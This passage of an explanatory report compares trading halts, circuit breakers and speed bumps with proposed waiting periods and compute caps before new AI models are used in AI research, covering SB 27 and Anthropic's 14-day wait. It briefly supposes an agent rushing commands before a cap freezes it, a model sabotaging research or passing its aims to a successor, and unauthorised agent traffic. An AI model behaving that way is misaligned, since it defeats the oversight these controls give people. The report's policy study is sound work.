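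The planted proposals provide the most direct evidence, because the auditor knows the right answer. The company should record the step at which reviewers missed each fault. Suppose reviewers opened 21 of the 30 proposals and vetoed 12 of those. Nine faults got past because nobody opened the proposal, and better notice, more staff or a longer window would help with those. Another nine got past someone who did open the proposal. Those call for clearer information or a proper test of the change, and a longer window would probably not help.

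If reviewers catch 12 of 30 planted proposals, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%, so the auditor should combine results over several quarters before comparing teams. Some of the planted faults should resemble Compound's, a mistake buried in a well-meant update, and others Beanstalk's, a harmful action with a harmless name. Software has to discard every planted proposal before execution, even if the reviewers approve it or the window closes without an answer.

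## What trading halts and speed bumps have shown

Auditors need good records to judge a delay, and stock exchanges keep some of the best, with a time and a price for every order. Their computers trade in thousandths of a second, while supervisors need seconds or minutes to respond. After the crash of 6 May 2010, American investigators analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of that day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

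The comparison with AI agents has limits. A price is a single number that changes almost continuously, so an exchange can stop trading when it falls by 7%. No such number shows how close an agent is to deleting a database. Exchanges can also cancel some trades afterwards, and someone who buys a share by mistake can usually sell it again, perhaps at a loss. A trading halt starts only after prices have moved, whereas a waiting period holds back each action before it takes effect.

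### The Flash Crash: five seconds in Chicago

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% or more within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, with no news to explain it. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, produced the official findings, available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

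Prices had been falling all day on bad news about European debt. Berman (2010) reported in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the SEC's investigation, that buyers stood ready to take about 100,000 E-mini contracts in the morning but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash, Two Years On* (Biesenbach and Cipriani, 2012) explains that the program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them to limit their risk. As other traders withdrew, these firms traded contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. By 2:40 there were buyers for only 15,000 contracts, and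 about four minutes later for about 1,000.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash*, using the exchange's records, that the high-frequency traders kept trading in the same pattern as prices fell.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds because the price was falling so fast. The price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 it was back at its level before the plunge.

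CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible because, while trading was stopped, there was no volume to drive the selling program and buy orders could build up.

Still, this was one pause in one crash, and a change in how trades were reported at nearly the same moment may also have helped prices recover. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) found that reports of trades in a fund tracking the same index had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders who had withdrawn because they distrusted their data may have returned once they could tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and his co-authors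 call this finding preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

The five-second pause can't have given people much time to think. A self-driving car must give a driver ten seconds just to take the wheel. Trading programs could use the pause, and a person might have cancelled an order, but nobody could have worked out what was wrong. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well on the day but warned that five seconds could be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

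The pause also failed to protect individual shares, many of which had their worst minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. Many of the firms that usually buy when others want to sell told Berman's colleagues that they had pulled back because they couldn't tell whether prices were moving that fast or their data was wrong. Many also had automatic pauses of their own, which started at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium crowd, in which everyone can see if they all stand or all sit, but not if only half of them stand.

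American exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have triggered that halt, because it could not begin after 2:30 in the afternoon.

The SEC soon approved a trading pause for any large stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced this with price bands, which let trading continue inside the band and stop it only if the price stays stuck at the edge. Berman favoured bands because they let a price recover by itself while making absurd trades, such as Accenture at one cent, much less likely.

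### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on orders that its software sent in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a botched update. A technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held old code that split large orders into small ones, and a change made years earlier meant that it no longer stopped once the large order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

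Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half's warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff could see a very large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show it, gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

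Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there too.

The unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, eventually reaching about $6.65 billion. At that rate, an automatic stop linked to the account's $2 million limit would have taken effect within a second. Even a limit a hundred times as high would have stopped the orders in under 90 seconds, without anyone first having to understand the fault. The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would not have depended on prices.

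The new single-stock halts helped somewhat. In a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), SEC chair Mary Schapiro credited them with limiting the effects. But the halts responded only to large price moves, and a firm can build up a ruinous position without moving any price by 10%. Cancelling trades didn't save Knight either. The New York Stock Exchange examined trading in about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six.

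### Fifteen minutes for the whole market

Exchanges call a market-wide halt a *circuit breaker*. American exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, after the Dow lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Under the rule in force during the Covid crash, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

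Exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts. The shortest halt originally lasted an hour. In 1996 the exchanges cut it to 30 minutes because they and the brokers had become faster at handling large imbalances between buyers and sellers. After some changes back and forth, they settled on 15 minutes in 2012.

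The early thresholds were set in points of the Dow, so they became stricter as the index rose. In October 1997 a fall of 350 points, by then only 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. When the market reopened, it fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and closed for the day. SEC staff later found little evidence that the market had needed a halt, and the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds that required much larger falls. A company that caps an AI agent's spending in dollars, or its commands per hour, will likewise need to raise the cap as the agent's normal workload grows.

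Nothing triggered the present rule until March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 triggered the 7% halt four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group, whose members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Second-to-second swings in quoted prices subsided after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. But comparing these days with other days doesn't show what would have happened without a halt, since the swings might have subsided anyway.

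*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* comes closer to answering that, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change around an event with the change over the same period in a comparison group. Immediately after markets reopened, prices swung more and the *spread*, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widened. But trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges announced similar results in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Investment Executive reports that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased in that research, though spreads also widened. The federation is the exchanges' trade group, so its conclusion deserves some caution, though it would not have wanted to find wider spreads.

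The halts therefore seem to have brought buyers back, though trading was rough for some minutes after reopening. The index still went lower after the halt on all four days, but that isn't necessarily a failure, because investors had good reasons to sell in March 2020.

Related futures at CME stopped trading late each time because CME did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, which took about a minute. In the meantime, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

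### China's four days, and the magnet effect

China's exchanges introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

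*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the breaker failed to stabilise the market, made prices slower to adjust to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. But the breaker was not the only cause of the selling. Investors were already worried about the economy and a weakening currency, and on 26 January the main Shanghai index fell 6.4% with no breaker in force.

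The most damaging explanation for China's experience is the *magnet effect*, in which people who expect a halt rush to trade before it, and their trading triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that this can happen even if no one panics.

Investors in the model disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow money to buy more. An optimist with $100 might borrow $300 and hold $400 of shares. A 25% fall would wipe out the $100, but while the market is open, the investor can sell some shares and repay part of the loan whenever prices drop. The investor can't sell during a closure, so bad news in that time could leave them owing more than the shares are worth.

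Optimists therefore reduce their borrowing before the market can close. As the price nears the threshold, they have to sell shares to pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth. The price then depends on the pessimists' valuation, even if they own a small part of the market's wealth, so it falls faster and swings more as it nears the threshold. This makes a halt more likely.

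Extra volatility can greatly raise the chance that an index reaches the threshold for a trading halt. Suppose an index is 1% above its threshold with 30 minutes of trading left, and it moves at random by about 0.1% a minute. It has a roughly 7% chance of touching the threshold before the close. If the fear of a halt doubles the size of those moves, the chance rises to about 36%, even with no greater tendency to fall.

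Chen and his co-authors also found support for the model's predictions in market data. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that the rule tends to lower prices and make them more volatile.

The Working Group rejected the magnet effect for the American thresholds of 7% and 13%. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.1% and never reached 7%, and on the four days with halts it kept falling after trading resumed but didn't reach 13%. This is weak evidence, because the index fell by 6% or more on five days that month and continued to 7% on four of them. The magnet effect also concerns what happens on the way to a threshold, so further falls afterwards don't count against it. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which no market fall has tested and which would stop investors from trading for the longest time.

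Differences in design may still explain why China's breaker did worse. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. Anyone who wanted to sell after the first Chinese halt knew that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day. American officials had made a similar criticism of the 1997 rule, whose second threshold was also close to the first and closed the market. Nobody has settled how best to design these rules, and *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as poorly understood and too little studied.

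### Speed bumps: 350 millionths of a second

A *speed bump* delays orders by a tiny amount all day, whatever prices are doing. It is a true waiting period, but too short for a person to use. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. Bollerman's *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren’t Aware Of* compares that to a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. Even a very quick human reaction, at about 0.2 seconds, takes nearly 600 times as long as the delay.

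The delay protects slower investors from faster computers. Suppose an investor has left an order with IEX to sell a share at the market price, currently $10.00. The price on another exchange rises to $10.02. A fast trader notices and sends IEX an order to buy at $10.00 before IEX has updated the investor's price. While that order travels through the coil, IEX's computer receives the new price and raises the investor's order to $10.02. This works only because IEX doesn't delay the price updates it receives. If it delayed them by the same 350 microseconds as incoming orders, the fast trader's order would still arrive first.

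Opponents argued that the delay would make IEX's quotes stale and unreliable. The SEC approved it in 2016, treating any delay under a millisecond as too small to matter, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Newest stock exchange looks to slow down high-speed traders*.

When IEX changed from a private trading venue to an exchange, it moved stocks to exchange trading in alphabetical order. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, used this as a natural experiment. A company's place in the alphabet has little to do with how its shares trade, so stocks that had moved could be compared with those that had not. Trading costs fell on average. Markets Media quotes Hu as finding that price discovery, the process by which prices absorb new information, also became more efficient overall.

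However, each stock got the speed bump and full exchange status together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Zhu (2022) compared IEX with NYSE American, which also introduced a speed bump. IEX's speed bump improved the market, but NYSE American's made little difference. Part of the benefit at IEX may have come from its new status, or from details of how its delay works.

From September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha held most incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds, but exempted certain orders that only offer to trade and never accept someone else's offer. A firm that had offered shares could therefore withdraw the offer while a buyer's order was still being held. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, found that this helped fast firms on Alpha and made trading worse in the market as a whole. But *Speed Segmentation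 on Exchanges* (2018), a Bank of Canada working paper, found no evidence that market-wide trading costs had changed. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate. Still, the exemption determines who gets to reconsider, so sellers would have the same advantage in a marketplace for AI agents that delayed buyers but let sellers cancel at once.

### Designing a halt for AI agents

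*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied language models trading in a simulated market. The models made familiar human errors, such as expecting recent price moves to continue. Their trades also followed their expectations very closely. People often change their minds about a share without selling it, and that inertia gives a market some protection that these models would not provide.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the study of slow trading agents discussed earlier, also simulated safeguards against crashes, including a hard limit that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. The limit kept agents from making a price shock worse. But when a fake headline set off the selling, 6% of runs with 400 agents still crashed, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends that such a limit stop an agent rather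 than make it sell, since forced sales by hundreds of agents would deepen the fall. It also places the fast safeguard in simple rules outside the language model, because the model is too slow to provide it.

Knight's losses and the fake-headline crashes both show the weakness of a trigger based only on results. Companies should also monitor what their agents are doing. If 212 orders come in and thousands go out, or an agent told to tidy one folder has deleted files in 30, software can stop the agent before anyone knows whether it has caused harm.

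A halt also has to cover nearly every participant. In the simulations, when a safeguard missed a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs. Real halts have also missed parts of the market. Accenture's shares collapsed while the E-mini was recovering, and futures kept trading for a minute after each halt in March 2020. A company that suspends one misbehaving agent should therefore also suspend any others that share its instructions or are working on its output.

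More sensitive triggers stop more harmless activity. With a trigger of three standard deviations, a measure of how unusual a price move is, the fast safeguard halted 400 agents running on Google's Gemini an average of 2.4 times per calm hour, compared with 1.5 times at five standard deviations. Agents running on DeepSeek's model, which moved prices less, were halted 0.6 and 0.2 times an hour at the same two settings. A threshold that suits one model can cause too many needless halts with another, so a company that switches models should retest its thresholds.

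The magnet effect occurs because investors can't reduce their risk during a closure, so they rush to sell before it. This suggests that a halt on AI agents should block new actions but let owners cancel pending ones and restore earlier versions. Bands like those on single stocks can also make full halts less frequent by blocking only the proposed actions that fall outside them. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks might also learn to rush, sending its remaining commands just before it reaches a cap that would freeze it. A rate limit would give it less opportunity to do this by spreading out its actions.

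A halt also needs a rule for when it ends. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for economies of AI agents, with responses ranging from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Trading halts instead end on a timer, which works when traders only need time to reconsider and place new orders. A timed halt would not have fixed Knight's faulty server, which would have started losing money again after 15 minutes.

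But requiring a full explanation before a restart could keep a system shut for a very long time. The CFTC assembled the E-mini data within weeks because the contract trades on a single exchange. The SEC had to combine share-trading data from all the other exchanges, which took until mid-August, more than three months after a crash that lasted minutes. Activity by AI agents from many companies would probably be at least as hard to reconstruct. A practical rule would therefore allow a restart once staff have isolated the faulty agents, even if nobody yet knows why they failed.

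## Waiting periods before a new AI model may be used in AI research

In 2026, several people proposed a delay between the time a company finishes training a more capable AI model and the time it first uses that model for AI research. Unlike a trading halt, this delay would begin before anything has gone wrong. It would give the company's safety staff, outside evaluators and, if legislators agree, a government agency time to test the model. It would also slow the process by which AI models help to build better ones, even if the tests found no problems.

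### How AI models help to build AI models

In recursive self-improvement, researchers use each new model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and grade the results with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of this work while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with nobody involved. Parekh thinks the industry has reached the second stage.

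In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. For years AI companies have used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data, which he considers unremarkable. "Full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), his term for models building their successors without human intervention or understanding, isn't possible yet but may be soon. He thinks any company that attempted it would be doing something dangerous.

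METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that METR attributed 80% of the recent speed-up to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computers too, and the extra computers also speed up progress. How much of the speed-up comes from AI affects which kind of limit would work best.

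### Sixty to ninety days in law, fourteen at Anthropic

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a five-part law under which companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, admit embedded evaluators, observe a waiting period, and hold back models whose capabilities had outgrown their safety and security. The waiting period would start at "perhaps 60 to 90 days", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Until it ended, a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later frontier models.

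Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Operators of a nuclear reactor push control rods further in when the reaction runs too fast, and the agency could similarly extend the wait to slow the loop.

In September, Amodei (2026) gave his reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He still opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely.

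Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it from the start. Parekh notes that Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei also said that the number of days may rise, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals.

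Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says it used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this estimate is only slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers are still looking for better methods, and the January run will benefit from whatever they find.

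### Nine months in the first version

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in response to an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They spent less than a week on their proposals and called them tentative. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and argues for slowing it. In August, the group had suggested a much longer wait.

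They offered four options. The simplest was a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would reserve most of a company's computing, for instance 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. The most ambitious would have independent assessors enforce a maximum level of risk. The last, an earlier version of Amodei's waiting period, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training "perhaps 9 months" earlier.

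Nine months is three times the upper end of Amodei's range and almost 20 times Anthropic's wait. If a company finished a better model every two months, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest one about three quarters of the time. Under a nine-month wait, they would always be at least four models behind.

Lifland and colleagues had another reason for a long wait besides slowing the loop. A sufficiently capable model with aims of its own could sabotage research or train its successor to share those aims, and keeping the newest models out of research delays the point at which one could do so. A 14-day wait gives this protection for 14 days, after which the model starts work unless somebody has found a reason to stop it.

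### What starts the clock, and what stays allowed

"After training" is a vague starting point for a waiting period, because companies keep adjusting a model long after it first becomes useful. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a more exact one: the day the company files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and companies save these copies regularly during training. Under her rule, nobody inside the company may use a checkpoint for anything beyond safety testing until a set number of calendar days after that filing.

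The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but any change to them changes the hash, as in Compound's timelock. A company therefore can't file one model, test it for ten days, and then deploy a version it has trained further.

Training would continue during the waiting period. A company could file one checkpoint on day 0 and a stronger one on day 5, then use the first from day 10 and the second from day 15. Researchers would always be working with a version at least ten days old, but new versions could arrive as often as before. Wang considered blocking further training too, but decided against it because companies would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and researchers' untried ideas would accumulate and produce a sudden jump once training resumed.

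She would start with a 10-day wait and might raise it to 90 days as models grow more capable. Some faults take a long time to appear, such as those that occur only when many agents work together, a task lasts for weeks, or a model builds up memories. Ten days of tests cannot show what an agent does in its third week unless testers can speed the task up. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised agent traffic in May but understood it only in July, so a 14-day wait would have ended before they understood the problem.

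The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements would therefore add up until one of them triggered the rule. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a company could avoid ever waiting by making many small improvements. Models below a fixed level of capability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Wang does not specify the penalty or define "substantially", and the rule's effect would depend heavily on that definition.

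Under her fast path, if a harmful model were already doing damage and its developer had just trained a patched one that could counter it, the auditor could release that one checkpoint early, and only for dealing with that incident. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision within a fixed time. Unlike Beanstalk's emergency function, the fast path could not authorise arbitrary actions. But an auditor would still have to judge, probably within hours, whether releasing a barely tested model was safer than withholding it during the emergency.

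### How much time a wait would buy

Each AI model helps to produce the next, unlike the shocks to Beer's institutions, so delaying the use of one in AI research also delays the models that follow. Lifland, and separately Gould and Bostock, simulated how much later those models would arrive. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

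| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's and the last is from Gould and Bostock. They measure different events. In these forecasts, AI that matches the best human researchers, and so can take over AI research completely, would come first, followed by AI that can do nearly all office work as well as top experts, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. The same policy can therefore delay one milestone by two months and another by four without contradiction.

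The delays are modest because research doesn't stop during the wait. As Gould and Bostock explain, it carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model get through as much work as the new one would have helped them do in 50 days. They lose 10 days, and ten such models in a row would cost them 100. If the new model would have doubled their speed, one 60-day wait would cost 30 days. (The earlier formula for adding a wait to each cycle gives the full slowdown only if work stops.)

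This also helps explain why the later milestones are delayed more. More waiting periods come before them, and each one slows research more once AI does most of the work, because a 60-day-old model will by then be much further behind the newest.

In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid part of the delay by improving its models in small steps. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions. They depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve once it does its own research, which nobody has yet observed. A different forecast could change the figures substantially.

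Even so, the estimated delays are much shorter than Amodei hopes for. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would produce a delay of 126 days, about a third of a year. Each day of waiting produces 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days, but only 2.1 when it is 60. If the second ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and if the ratio kept falling, the wait would have to be longer. The agency's power to extend the period would then matter more than its starting length.

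### Limiting research computing instead

AI research needs researchers to think of ideas and computers to test them, so a government could limit the computers instead of delaying the use of new models. Lifland and Romeo Dean compare the two approaches in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (posted as elifland and romeo, 2026). A *compute cap* limits the share of its computing that a company may use to make models more capable, while a *deployment lag*, their name for the waiting period, limits which models may help with the research. They also describe a *freeze*, which bars any model above a chosen level of capability from AI research, however old the model is.

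Lifland and Dean judge caps about as good as lags, or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later.

A formula that Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows why a cap acts at once. It makes progress in AI software proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

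where labour includes work by both people and AI. Suppose a company that spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research has to cut that to 15%. If labour stays the same, progress falls to 52% of its former speed. In fact labour would fall too, because AI agents run on the same computers. If it fell in the same proportion, progress would drop to 23%. By contrast, suppose that a lag deprives the company of its newest model and so reduces labour by 20%. Progress falls only to 88%. The lag becomes more powerful as AI takes over the research and the newest model pulls further ahead of the permitted one.

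The 64% and 15% come from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project. The 64% is from their illustration of how a company might divide its computing now. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", their term for very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They call this estimate rough and think a year would most likely still be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to agree on something more durable.

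Companies could use the remaining computers to serve customers. In the same illustration, the share used this way rises from 19% to 51%. Customers might well get cheaper or faster service from existing models but wait longer for better ones.

A cap needs careful accounting. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen would have each company log every job its chips run, then use both AI and human checking to sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define capabilities research precisely. They think additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might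 really be using 21%.

A company could evade a waiting period by complying on the computers that an auditor sees and running its new model on others. The auditor therefore needs more than a hash and a calendar, although a waiting period looks easier to check than a limit on computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this makes verified accounts of how computing is used necessary for almost any limit on research, even one that never mentions computing. A government that built the accounting for either policy would have most of what it needed for the other.

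Moving computing from customers to safety research may be a better first step than either policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare two ways a company could find more computing for safety research. It can take it from capabilities research, which delays new models, or from customers, which doesn't. In the main version of the model, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Taking enough computing from customers early on lowers that to 51%, and the best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. When the initial chance is 25%, taking computing from customers alone lowers it to 14%. These results depend on assumed values for how well safety research works, but they suggest that a company that waits 60 days without putting more computing into safety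 may be giving up the larger benefit.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, a week after Amodei's essay, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a California bill that contains both a cap and a lag. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill leaves the cap's percentage and the lag's length blank. The cap and the lag would begin on 1 April 2027.

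Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, explain its terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. It would apply to any "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The lag would run from the last change to a model's weights. During the lag, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use anything the model produced to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

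The waiting period would restart whenever the model's weights changed, so a company that updated its model weekly would presumably have to set aside an unchanged copy and wait out the period before using it in AI research.

| Proposal | Length | Start of the clock | What the new model may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August | About nine months | End of training | Anything except AI research |
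| Anna Wang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Hash filed with an auditor | Inside the company, only safety testing and further training |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, extendable | End of training | Anything except capabilities research |
| Anthropic | 14 days | End of training | Anything except capabilities research |
| SB 27 | Not yet set | Last change to the weights | Further training, evaluation, sale to customers, safety and security work |

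Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that both the lag and the cap apply only to models above the 10²⁵ threshold. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a threshold in arithmetic operations becomes outdated, much as the early circuit breakers' fixed point thresholds did. A small model trained this month may already outperform the large model from several months ago that the lag would allow, and a company could use the small one for its research without waiting. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or rewrite the exemption for models below the threshold.

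Companies might avoid the waiting period in other ways. Only spending on research into models above the threshold counts toward the $1 billion, so a developer could shift its spending to smaller models and perhaps stop being "very large". A start-up could also use a frontier company's newest model for AI research immediately, and the results might reach that company.

Developers would have to report each month how they divide their computing, but independent checks on those reports would be required only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. The state agency in charge, the Office of Emergency Services, could not conduct audits before then. From July 2027 it could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum for safety computing. Only the attorney general could bring a case. A court could order a company to stop, or fine it for each day of each violation, up to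 the greater of $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue. The bill also leaves that percentage blank.

White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. That leaves only 87 days before 1 April to pass the bill and fill in its blanks, whereas the European Union took 45 months to go from proposing its AI Act to applying the first prohibitions. Lifland and colleagues fear that even 1 April may be too late, because one of them expects AI to match the best human researchers by about May 2027.

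Congress might also overrule California. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that nobody has formally introduced, would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that other California legislators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI on the same day as SB 27, so SB 27 is not the strictest bill before the legislature.

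### Too short

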